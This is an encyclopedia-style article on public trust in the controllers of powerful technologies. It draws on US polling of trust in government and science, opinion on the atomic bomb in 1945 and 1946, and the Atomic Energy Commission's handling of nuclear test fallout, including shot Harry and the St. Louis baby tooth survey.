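# Public trust in those who control powerful technologies, and acceptance of their governance

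## What trust in the controllers of a technology means, and how it has changed

Public trust in the controllers of a powerful technology is the willingness of ordinary people, who cannot check the technology for themselves, to rely on those in charge of it. The controllers are the scientists, companies and state bodies that build, own or supervise the technology, such as the operator of a nuclear plant, the agency that licenses the plant, or the firm that trains an AI model. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters study this trust because it affects which technologies people will tolerate and which rules they will accept.

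Very few people can inspect a reactor, a virus laboratory or an AI model, and *Nuclear Power* (Brennan, 2026) points out that nobody can expect every member of the public to master nuclear engineering. People therefore judge those in charge. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (Tang, Wei and Ren, 2026), a research review, describes how people rely on experts, regulators and organisations to define a danger, monitor it and step in when conditions change. Perceived risk, which is how dangerous people think something is rather than what experts estimate, depends partly on that reliance. People may tolerate a serious hazard if they trust the authority managing it, yet reject a moderate one when that trust is missing.

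### Trust, distrust, competence and motives

Institutional trust is willingness to rely on an organisation whose work one cannot personally check. Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. A person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Risk researchers, however, often use "social trust" to mean trust in organisations. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study of genetically modified food, uses the term for trust in producers, regulators and research institutes.

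Distrust is the expectation that a controller will deceive, fail or serve itself. Someone who has never heard of a regulator lacks trust in it but does not distrust it. Stuhm, Baumann and Weil (2026), in *Renewable energy acceptance and responsible actors*, also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust, and add a middle position, "critical trust", in which people rely on an institution while continuing to question it. These are all public attitudes, which are separate from how reliable an organisation actually is. Brennan, drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, argues that audits can make an industry more trustworthy without making anyone trust it more. They can even deepen distrust if layers of procedure obscure who is accountable.

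Trust also has two parts. Trust in competence is the belief that a controller has the expertise and resources to manage the danger. Trust in motives is the belief that it is honest and cares about the people exposed. *Tangled Webs of Trust* (Hawkins, 2024), an interview study of fracking regulation in England, describes these as perceived ability and perceived willingness to protect the public. In the model in *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, past performance supports belief in competence, while shared values support belief in good intentions. If so, a spotless safety record will not win over people who think the operator's goals differ from their own. In the renewable energy studies that Stuhm and colleagues review, trust in motives affects acceptance more strongly than trust in competence.

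In practice, belief in competence and belief in goodwill are hard to separate. *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)*, a survey of people living near the Qinshan plant in China, treats them as separate influences but allows that failures of competence may also reduce belief in goodwill. Hawkins found that people's view of an institution was linked to their view of the officials who represented it and of the wider political system.

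Recent American polling shows how far the two judgments can diverge. The Partnership for Public Service's *Steady Opposition* found that 65% of Americans call federal civil servants competent, up from 57% a year earlier. Yet only 27% trust the federal government, according to Partnership polling reported in Marketplace's *Why trust in the federal government is down in the dumps* (2026). Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports that this share is ten points higher than in 2025. These questions concern somewhat different groups, however. Max Stier, the Partnership's head, told Marketplace that "federal government" makes people think of bickering politicians in Washington, not the civil servant who may be a neighbour.

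Most technologies have both private and public controllers, so relative trust, meaning how much a person trusts government compared with the companies it would regulate, also matters. Stuhm and colleagues surveyed 1,155 people in Germany by telephone in early 2023. Those who trusted government more saw more benefits and fewer disadvantages in renewable energy, but also reported more negative feelings about it. Those who trusted corporations more had warmer feelings but saw fewer benefits and more disadvantages, which is an odd combination. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether people's trust or their views on renewable energy came first. The results do suggest that a single score for "trust in institutions" would have hidden the differences between these two groups.

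### Accepting a technology and accepting its governance

Acceptance of a technology is willingness to live with it. Tang and colleagues distinguish acceptance from tolerance, in which people endure a risk without endorsing it. Acceptance of governance is separate, and can mean support for having rules, acceptance of a particular authority's decision, or compliance with a rule.

Accepting a technology, supporting rules for it, agreeing with an authority's decision and complying with that decision are four different things. For example, one village resident may want a speed limit on the main street because they would prefer no cars there at all. A neighbour who drives every day may also want a limit, but believe the council chose 20 miles an hour in order to collect fines. The neighbour disagrees with the council's decision but keeps to the limit because there is a speed camera.

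Opinion on energy follows the same pattern. Stuhm and colleagues cite European case studies with 86% support for renewables in general and 62% for wind projects. They also cite an experiment in which 79% of wind-power supporters would accept a nearby wind farm without compensation. Much of the local opposition is therefore probably about siting, design and who made the decision. In Pearson (2026), *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the science communication specialist Kathleen Hall Jamieson similarly argues that people often object to the policies that follow from research rather than to the research itself. A person who dislikes regulation will dislike a finding that leads to it, and a pollster may record that as distrust of scientists.

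A refusal is therefore weak evidence of distrust. Tang and colleagues list three possible reasons for it: the danger feels too great, the people in charge seem unreliable, or the burden seems unfair. Each needs a different response. Clearer explanation may reassure people who fear the danger, and a demonstration of honesty and competence may reassure those who doubt the people in charge. Residents who think their town was chosen unfairly will want a say in the decision, however much they trust the engineers.

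### How surveys measure trust

Most of the long-running data on trust come from single questions with a short scale of answers. In the oldest American series, pollsters ask how often people trust the federal government to do the right thing, and count those who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". The polling company Gallup asks how much confidence people have in each of a list of institutions, from "a great deal" to "very little". Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. A few academic projects use longer sets of questions that cover competence and motives separately, but these rarely go back far.

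The first weakness is question wording, which Gallup (2026) warns in its survey notes can introduce error or bias. Pew's *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government in September 2025, on the traditional question. A Fox News poll in June 2026 put the share at 25% (*Trump Humiliated by Devastating Fox News Poll*, The Daily Beast), and the Partnership's polling put it at 27%. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that 44% trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Comparing the 17% with the 44% would wrongly suggest that trust had recovered. Even the same question can give unsteady results. In October 2011 Pew recorded 20% on the traditional question, and fifteen days later CBS and the *New York Times* recorded 10%. Only polls from the same series can show a trend, and a single poll can show very little.

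The other weakness is that a general mood can be mistaken for a judgment of one agency. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which is the most likely reason for both changes. This is a form of spillover, the transfer of fear or distrust from one technology or controller to another.

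People still distinguish between agencies when pollsters name them. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a survey of 1,063 adult citizens in February 2026, found that 36% considered the Food and Drug Administration trustworthy and 31% untrustworthy, while 26% considered the tax service trustworthy and 31% untrustworthy. A poll about "the government" is therefore a poor guide to what people think of the particular body that oversees a reactor or a laboratory.

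### Government and institutions, 1958 to 2026

The National Election Study, an academic survey, first asked the traditional question in 1958. The table shows selected readings from the series Bell compiled.

| Date | Trust the government in Washington always or most of the time | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 73% | National Election Study |
| October 1964 | 77% | National Election Study |
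| October 1972 | 53% | National Election Study |
| December 1974 | 36% | National Election Study |
| October 1980 | 25% | National Election Study |
| November 1985 | 49% | CBS/*New York Times* |
| June 1994 | 17% | Gallup |
| October 2001 | 60% | Gallup |
| October 2011 | 10% | CBS/*New York Times* |
| May 2024 | 22% | Pew |
| September 2025 | 17% | Pew |

Trust more than halved in the decade after 1964. It partly recovered in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s, and jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since 2007 the smoothed trend has stayed below 30%.

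The 2026 readings are lower than earlier ones in the same series. Fox News recorded 25%, down from 32% in both 2024 and 2025. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Gallup found record lows on all five of its measures of trust in the federal government. Trust in the executive branch was 33%, below the previous low of 40% recorded in 1974, after Watergate, and again in 2024 (International Business Times, *Trust In the Executive Branch Hits Lowest Level Ever*, 2026). Trust was 28% for the legislative branch and 46% for the courts. Trust in the government's handling of international problems fell 12 points in a year, from the 45% reported in Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*. Two decades earlier, all five measures were above 50%.

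Confidence in other institutions has also fallen. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports an average of 27% across 14 institutions in June 2026, one point above the record low of 2023. The average fell steeply in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, rose in 2020 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and then fell again. Confidence in 12 of the 14 institutions is at or near its lowest point, and confidence in large technology companies, which Gallup tracks separately, is at a new low of 20%.

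Among the exceptions, banks and organised labour each stand seven points above their lows, and small business, at 67%, is close to its average since 1997. In 2025, Gallup found that a majority had confidence in three of 18 institutions: small business (70%), the military (62%) and science (61%) (Deseret News, 2025). *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that local and state government also do better, at 67% and 55%. In the same Gallup poll, 51% trusted the democratic judgment of the American people, down from 86% in 1976. That question is close to social trust but not the same, since a person can doubt how a neighbour votes and still trust the neighbour in other ways.

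Events explain much of the timing of the declines in trust. Bell links the first decline to the escalation of the Vietnam War, then Watergate and a worsening economy, and the decline after 2001 to the Iraq War and the financial crisis. Gallup adds inflation and scandals within single institutions, such as abuse by clergy. Events explain less well why trust did not fully recover in better times. Gallup notes that recoveries have rarely reached the previous high, which is consistent with the psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

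Partisanship, the other common explanation, cannot account for the first collapse in trust, which crossed party lines. In Bell's figures, trust fell from 80% to 36% among Democrats and from 73% to 38% among Republicans between 1964 and 1974. Partisanship fits the recent swings much better. Between May 2024 and September 2025, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Yet even the president's own party now trusts the government far less than the opposition did in 1964. *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, from the Weidenbaum Center, reports from surveys between May 2025 and March 2026 that trust divides by geography and economic security as well as party.

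International figures give little support to a broader theory, which Hawkins takes from the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Ulrich Beck, that declining trust is a feature of modern society. In more than 140 countries surveyed since 2006, median confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks has risen, and confidence in national governments has changed little, according to Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026). The long decline in American trust therefore needs explanations specific to the United States.

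### Scientists

Scientists have kept far more trust than the governments that fund and regulate them. In October 2025, 77% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*. That share had fallen from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023. Over the same period, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, including police officers and business leaders, which suggests that the decline reflected a general mood at least as much as anything scientists did.

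How much confidence in medical scientists has changed depends heavily on the starting date. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people with a great deal of confidence in them rose from 24% in 2016 to a peak of 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by October 2025. Measuring from the peak therefore exaggerates the long-term loss, though the share with confidence of any strength did slip from 84% in 2016 to 79% in 2025. The General Social Survey, an academic survey that has asked about the scientific community since 1973, shows a similar pattern. Pearson reports that the share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% for fifty years, while the share with a great deal fell sharply in 2022.

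In Britain, too, fewer people now trust science strongly. In a survey published in April 2026, 84% had at least some trust in science, but the share who trusted it "a lot" had fallen from 63% in 2020 to 34%. The largest international study, which Pearson also describes, surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023, using 12 questions on scientists' competence, integrity, openness and benevolence. The average score was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nigeria and Kenya scored high, Russia and Kazakhstan scored low, and the United States was in the top third. Respondents rated scientists lower on openness than on the other qualities. In a separate survey of 28 countries in 2025, 76% trusted scientists and 49% trusted government leaders.

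The American change has occurred largely among Republicans, whose confidence in scientists fell from 85% in 2020 to 65% in 2025, while that of Democrats stayed at about 90%. The political scientist James Druckman attributes part of the split, which opened around 2005 to 2010, to people changing parties. Religious voters, who had long trusted science less, moved towards the Republicans, and graduates moved towards the Democrats. Such moves can widen the gap between the parties without anyone changing their mind about science. They cannot explain the whole split, because most of the Republican fall came within the 20 months after April 2020, too quickly for gradual party switching to account for it. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat points instead to politicians who, from the mid-1990s, won support by presenting scientists as part of an intellectual elite. The international study fits that view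 reasonably well. Lower trust was associated with right-wing politics in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain, but in some countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, it was associated with left-wing politics or with neither side. Niels Mede, who co-led the study, suggests that the direction may depend on which leaders have encouraged their voters to doubt science.

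## The American atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946: confidence in officials and scientists

The long polling series on trust in government begins only in 1958. Evidence of how much Americans trusted the people who controlled the bomb in 1945 and 1946 comes from polls on particular decisions and from one unusually thorough set of interviews.

### Who controlled the bomb

In August 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Army had built them in secret through the Manhattan Project, with Britain as a junior partner. Congress then had to choose between military and civilian control of atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill, which the War Department released in October 1945, favoured military control and strict peacetime secrecy. It had effectively failed by December, and in August 1946 a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became law and put atomic energy under civilian control.

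Diplomats meanwhile discussed "international control", under which a world body would regulate atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the main plans. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, published in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Under it, a new United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a possible military use. The agency would spread those plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

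Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, changed it in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely. His version left mining and refining to private companies, removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

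### The scientists' campaign

Many of the scientists who built the bomb did not want the Army to keep control of it. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) traces how they organised. Groups formed at the Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories, but stayed quiet for two months after Hiroshima at the War Department's request. They broke their silence in response to the May-Johnson bill, and by the end of October 1945 they had founded a national federation in Washington. Most of the activists were young, rank-and-file researchers. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, stayed out of the movement.

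The activists lectured, broadcast, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and published a book called *One World or None*. They warned that other countries would soon build bombs, that no defence existed and that only international control could prevent an atomic war.

Much of the public already believed the first of these warnings. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of American opinion on arms control, reports a September 1945 poll in which about four in five people said other countries would work out how to make the bomb. Telling some respondents beforehand that most scientists expected this within ten years raised the share by only five points. Because so many people already believed it, the poll could hardly have shown a large effect.

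Graham argues that the activists lost credibility because many of them had opposed the bombing of Japan. In an informal poll at the Chicago laboratory, only 15% of scientists supported using the bomb in whatever way would make Japan surrender, while most wanted some kind of demonstration. These scientists' views were far from the public's, but that difference does not measure how much the public trusted them.

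In Drueding's account, the movement helped defeat the May-Johnson bill and pass McMahon's, but public support at home could not change the minds of foreign leaders. Anti-communist suspicion then made it harder for politically active scientists to get security clearances. Political and financial troubles had more or less ended the movement by 1950.

### Was the bomb a good thing?

In late August 1945, Gallup found that 69% of Americans thought developing the atomic bomb was a good thing and 17% a bad thing. In the same poll, 85% approved of using it against Japan. Japan had just announced its surrender, and George Gallup attributed the results to a belief that the bomb had hastened the end of the war and opened the way to useful atomic energy. The answers show that most Americans accepted the technology, but they are weak evidence of whether people trusted those who controlled it.

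Americans soon became less favorable toward the bomb but continued to want it. In a later Gallup poll reported by Time, 55% still thought that developing the bomb had been a good idea, while 70% wanted the country to go on making bombs, up from 61% in May 1946. At least some people therefore wanted more bombs even though they did not say that developing the bomb had been a good idea.

By 1998 opinion of the bomb's development had almost reversed, with 61% calling it a bad thing and 36% a good thing. Trust in government had fallen steeply by then, but Americans had also lived through an arms race, the hydrogen bomb and fallout from nuclear tests. Two polls half a century apart are not enough to separate these causes. Views of the decision to bomb Japan changed less, and a majority still approved in 2005. When researchers repeated a 1945 poll in 2015, 14.4% said the United States should not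 have used atomic bombs at all, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). In the original poll, 4.5% said so.

### The Cornell surveys of 1946

The fullest evidence on confidence in the bomb's controllers comes from a national study that a committee of the Social Science Research Council planned around the Navy's atomic tests at Bikini. Researchers working through Cornell University surveyed the public in June and August 1946, before and after the tests, using ordinary polls and long interviews. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported the findings from both. Eberhart (1947), who helped prepare the interview findings, summarised them in the *Bulletin*.

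By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Almost everyone stressed its destructive power. Yet when interviewers asked people how worried they were, half said not at all and many others said very little. A quarter said they were worried.

Americans saw a high risk from the bomb even though they worried little about it. Only one in seven of the unworried argued that it posed no threat to the country. In December 1945, the National Opinion Research Center had found that 59% saw a "very real danger" of an atomic attack on the United States within 25 years.

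Most people who were not worried gave reasons that had little to do with the bomb. They said worrying would do no good, they were too busy, or the problem belonged to the government or the scientists. One, who knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, said, "I let the government worry about it." Another assumed that the "head officials" would know how to use it.

People also had great faith in American science, which weakened the scientists' warning that there was no defence against the bomb. A quarter agreed with the warning, but well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before other countries could build bombs. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could invent a defence against it.

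Polls on official policy also suggest confidence. Graham reports that 60% to 69% of people were satisfied with the government's policy on the bomb in February 1946, and again a year later. President Truman's general approval rating fell by more than 50 points between April 1945 and December 1946, so this satisfaction did not just reflect his popularity.

### Why people refused to give the bomb to the United Nations

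Most of the same public opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Gallup asked four times whether the UN Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs. Support was 19% in August 1945, 24% that October, 25% in April 1946 and 18% in October 1946, according to Graham. In every poll, at least 64% wanted the United States (or, in the 1945 wording, the United States and England) to keep the secret.

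Most of the opponents Eberhart describes had just told their interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon. In polls from June and August 1946 that Graham collected, more than half of people even thought that another country already knew how to make one. People can consistently want to guard a secret that they expect to get out soon, because a lead of a few years is worth keeping if they fear what the next owner will do with the bomb. But Eberhart found that many people had never connected the two beliefs.

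Americans reasoned that the world was safe from atomic war as long as only the United States had the bomb, because they trusted that their country had no wish to attack anyone. Very few considered that other countries might see the monopoly differently. Most believed that Russia could not be relied on to be friendly, and they often connected this suspicion with their wish to keep the secret of the bomb. Their distrust also made international control seem reckless. *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (Gallup, 1946) reported that Americans overwhelmingly disapproved of Russia's conduct after it delayed withdrawing its troops from Iran.

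But growing distrust of Russia cannot be the whole explanation. The share of Americans who expected Russia to cooperate averaged about 48% in the last three years of the war, then 37% from October 1945 to the end of 1946. Opposition to putting the secret under the UN hardly changed, from 73% in August 1945 to 75% in October 1946. Many people apparently wanted to keep the bomb even when they trusted Russia more.

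Most people supported international rules on atomic weapons, although most would not accept United Nations authority over the American secret. Graham's polls from March 1946 show that 72% wanted a world organisation to pass and enforce a law against making atomic bombs in any country, and 75% wanted international inspectors with the power to search any property anywhere. In July, 58% preferred eventual international control to leaving each country free to make its own bombs.

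The National Opinion Research Center later asked whether people would still favour international control if it meant accepting particular conditions. The table shows the share who said yes, using figures from Graham's collection.

| Condition | February 1947 | October 1947 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN inspectors check every country | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| Stop making atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
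| Put atomic factories under an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Give the agency all the information it needs | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Destroy all existing bombs | 39% | 40% | 57% |

People were much more willing to accept inspection than to give up information or bombs that the United States already had. Willingness to destroy bombs rose in 1949, just after news of the first Soviet atomic test. The question's wording had also changed to stress that all other countries would do the same, so the test may not fully explain the rise.

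Misunderstanding also contributed to the opposition. Most of the people who rejected UN control in the Cornell interviews thought it meant giving the secret away to foreign countries. According to Graham, opponents of international control encouraged this idea by telling the press, inaccurately, that its supporters wanted to share the secret. In July 1946, a month after Baruch presented his plan, only 29% of people had heard of it. The polls are therefore better evidence of attitudes to the bomb and the UN than of considered opinions about the Baruch Plan.

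Scholars disagree about how much these attitudes affected the negotiations. Graham argues that public support for international control helped push a reluctant Truman into talks, while opposition to sharing the secret limited what he could offer. Baruch followed the polls closely and wanted to keep talking until the public accepted his delegation's view. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the talks would have failed anyway for several other reasons. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, were not convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. American opinion probably did not decide the outcome, but public satisfaction with official policy gave the administration little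 reason to negotiate more seriously.

### Trust or remoteness?

Eberhart attributed the public's calm mainly to a general lack of interest in anything outside daily life, rather than to trust. She gave less weight to people's beliefs about the bomb and the security they drew from the American monopoly. A third of the public could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for, and fewer than four in ten listened to radio programmes about world affairs. One man said that the building business was too complicated to leave him time to worry about the bomb. Another respondent, who was picking apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to think about it.

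People can also leave the problem to the government out of resignation. One respondent compared the bomb to earthquakes, which nobody can prevent by lying awake at night. Another expected the government to "take care of its own" and saw no need to worry about something beyond one's control. That answer expresses both trust and resignation, and Eberhart does not report how many people gave each kind of reason. The interviews show that some people trusted officials and scientists with the bomb, but not how much of the national calm came from that trust.

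Ignorance may also help to explain the opposition to UN control. In February 1947, 64% of college graduates supported international control, compared with 55% of the public, and people who had heard of the Baruch Plan were almost ten points more favourable than average. But graduates were also more hopeful about cooperation with Russia, by 7 to 17 points in polls from 1944 to 1946, so their support may have come as much from lower distrust as from better information. Eberhart doubted that repeating the facts would change much, because people could accept that other countries would soon have the bomb and still reason as if the American monopoly would last.

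She did expect a threatening incident involving the bomb to cause a strong public reaction. The Soviet test of 1949 was the nearest thing to one in those years, and officials assumed the public would respond with hysteria. According to Graham, they were wrong, and their mistake was a major reason for the decisions to build many more atomic bombs and develop the hydrogen bomb. Remoteness alone does not easily explain the lack of panic, since the danger had come closer. Trust in the government could explain it, but so could resignation like that of the man who compared the bomb to an earthquake.

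## Nuclear test fallout and the Atomic Energy Commission

Baruch's plan for an international atomic agency failed at the United Nations, but *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) links it to Congress's decision to put the development, production and control of atomic energy under a single American agency. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947. For the next 28 years it built the country's nuclear weapons, tested them and told the public whether the tests were safe.

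### One agency for weapons, promotion and safety

Making weapons was the AEC's main task under the 1946 law. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the law also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material, created a special class of atomic secrets called "restricted data", and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. A second law, in 1954, opened atomic energy to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage a nuclear industry and to write the rules protecting people from radiation. This left the agency responsible for making weapons, promoting atomic power and protecting the public, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

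These jobs conflicted because a strict safety ruling could delay a weapon or discourage investors. For fallout, the radioactive dust that falls from the cloud of a nuclear explosion, the conflict began before the 1954 law, as the AEC both ran the tests and measured the radiation they released.

Secrecy made it hard for anyone outside the AEC to check its results. A doctor or rancher who doubted the AEC's estimate of a radiation dose needed the AEC's own readings to challenge it. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was responsible for overseeing the agency, but it strongly supported nuclear weapons and had pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

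### Shot Harry and the sheep of southern Utah

The Korean War increased the demand for weapons and for a test site within the United States. President Truman approved one in the Nevada desert in December 1950. The AEC exploded the first bomb there on 27 January 1951 and had carried out about 100 atmospheric tests by 1962. Officials had recommended the area because few people lived there, but the wind often carried fallout east to towns and ranches, whose residents became known as downwinders.

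On 19 May 1953, the AEC exploded a 32-kiloton bomb code-named Harry at its Nevada test site. The bomb was about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The wind shifted and carried the cloud over St. George, Utah, a town of about 4,500 people. *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) identifies Harry as the test that exposed the population to the most fallout in the site's history.

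*Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) reconstructs what happened in the town. Frank Butrico, the AEC's radiation monitor there, recorded dangerously high levels at about nine in the morning. The test site gave him no clear instructions, so he went to the mayor, and the fallout peaked while they were talking. By noon Butrico had showered and changed his clothes on the test site's advice, and he later regretted not passing that advice on to anyone else. That afternoon the AEC recommended that residents stay indoors for three hours. The timing of the warnings is disputed, and Rice describes allegations that the AEC falsified a report about it.

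AEC officials arrived the next day to tell residents that the dust could not have hurt them. Butrico had orders to say that radioactivity was slightly above normal but harmless. In private, the commissioners worried about the programme. Eugene Zuckert, one of the five, told a meeting on 22 May that, given the public mood, one more incident could end testing in the United States.

Nearly 4,400 sheep died around St. George that spring and summer. Ranchers found animals with burns and lambs born without wool. The AEC sent veterinarians, one of whom wrote that radiation had at least contributed to the deaths, but in January 1954 the agency announced that radiation had nothing to do with them and blamed malnutrition and other causes. When the Bulloch family sued over the loss of 1,500 sheep, government witnesses would not confirm the veterinarians' findings, and in 1956 Judge A. Sherman Christensen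 ruled against the family. The AEC had also failed to report that it measured radiation in the sheep 25 days after the test, when the levels would have dropped considerably.

Scott Matheson, later governor of Utah, recalled that no one really believed the malnutrition story, but that "we were used to accepting whatever the government said". If his memory is accurate, people could disbelieve a particular AEC statement and still defer to the government. The Bullochs' lawsuit shows that some people did not defer.

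### How concealment became routine

The sociologist James Rice, who studied the AEC's internal documents, offers the most systematic explanation of its behaviour. In *Downwind of the Atomic State* (2015), he argues that officials relied on three false assumptions: that fallout would disperse predictably, that its effects did not build up and were the same for everyone, and that downwind residents were prone to panic.

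The first assumption proved wrong when the wind changed during shot Harry. The second assumption led officials to overlook people with unusual exposure, such as shepherds who worked outdoors and children who drank local milk. Radioactive iodine settles on pasture, passes from cows into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Good quotes Arthur Wolff, a Public Health Service official, who acknowledged in 1962 that iodine levels in milk near Cedar City, Utah, in May 1953 would have been comparable to those after the Windscale reactor fire in Britain in 1957. Wolff added that nobody had been looking at radiation inside the body at the time.

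The third assumption, that residents were likely to panic, made silence seem like a safety measure, because telling them about a high reading could itself be dangerous. Rice finds that officials kept reacting to problems after they arose and, having failed to contain the fallout, tried to control what the public thought and said about it. This kind of concealment can continue without a new conspiracy after each test, as long as staff keep following the same assumptions.

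False assumptions cannot explain everything the AEC did. It had the veterinarians' evidence about the sheep but published a conclusion that contradicted it. Butrico recalled that, two days after the Harry test, an official told monitors to quieten things down because complaints might lead to cuts in the programme. In Faculti's *Downwind of the Atomic State* (2023), an interview about a later book, Rice attributes the AEC's conduct to both organisational mistakes and a determination to keep testing at all costs.

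The AEC's secrecy extended well beyond the Nevada tests. In 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate secret Cold War research. It found that in 1947 the AEC had decided to keep wartime experiments on people secret because it feared bad publicity and lawsuits. Officials said in public that only national security justified secrecy, but they applied other criteria in private. If research was not classified, they might still tell those involved to keep it from the press. The AEC also hid its collection of human tissue to measure fallout, and those who collected the bones of stillborn infants used a cover story. ACHRE accepted that some of the secrecy was necessary, but it found little sign of a security reason for hiding the tissue collection.

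### Bravo, baby teeth and the test ban

Fallout became a national and international issue on 1 March 1954, when the AEC tested a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was at least twice as large as planned. Fallout landed on 236 Marshall Islanders and on the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The fishermen fell ill and one died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fear of fallout then spread across the United States, as radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions, turned up in wheat and milk in 1959.

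The AEC continued to reassure people. When the governor of South Dakota wrote to AEC chairman Lewis Strauss in 1954, Strauss replied that the amount of fallout there was small. In a pamphlet quoted on the website Fourmilab, the AEC told people living near the Nevada site that "your best action is not to be worried about fall-out".

Outsiders could not read the AEC's files but could measure the fallout themselves. After a rainstorm in 1957, John Willard, a professor at the South Dakota School of Mines, found radiation in a puddle at 2,500 times the usual level. Yates-Doerr's *From Red Dust to Distrust* reports that officials disputed the reading and scolded Willard for worrying people.

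In 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The body stores strontium in growing bones and teeth, much as it does calcium. Baby teeth form before birth and in infancy, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven records the strontium that the mother and baby took in years earlier. The St. Louis baby tooth survey eventually collected around 300,000 teeth, which made its evidence much harder to dismiss than one professor's reading. In 1961 its director, the physician Louise Reiss, published early results in *Science* showing that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the 1950s.

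The survey measured exposure, so it could not show how many children would become ill. But people did not have to trust the AEC to believe the result. The St. Louis group obtained far more material by telling parents what it was for than the AEC had by gathering infants' bones under a cover story.

A campaign against testing grew during the same years. Boyer reports that by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted a temporary halt to tests to continue. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China did not sign, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

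Distrust of the AEC probably explains only a small part of this support. Opposition to testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union worsened and rose when they improved, which suggests that many people weighed fallout against the Soviet threat. Others knew too little to have a view of the AEC's honesty. In a broadcast from the testing period, held by WGBH, a journalist cited two surveys in which at least a third of Americans had never heard of fallout.

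Interest also faded quickly once the treaty took effect, although testing continued underground. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The public had supported a rule that would reduce the danger and was content to let the government negotiate it.

### The breakup of the AEC in 1974

By the late 1960s the AEC's critics were more concerned with civilian reactors. They argued that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection were too weak, and that it should not be regulating an industry it had helped to create. The AEC had tried to deal with this conflict by putting its regulatory staff under a separate director in 1961 and moving them to a different location in 1963, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both promoting and regulating the industry.

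In 1973 the AEC asked Congress to separate its regulatory and development functions by law. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power favoured this, which suggests that supporters also thought it harmful to have a regulator that people did not believe. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to oversee civilian nuclear safety, and an agency for energy research and development that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

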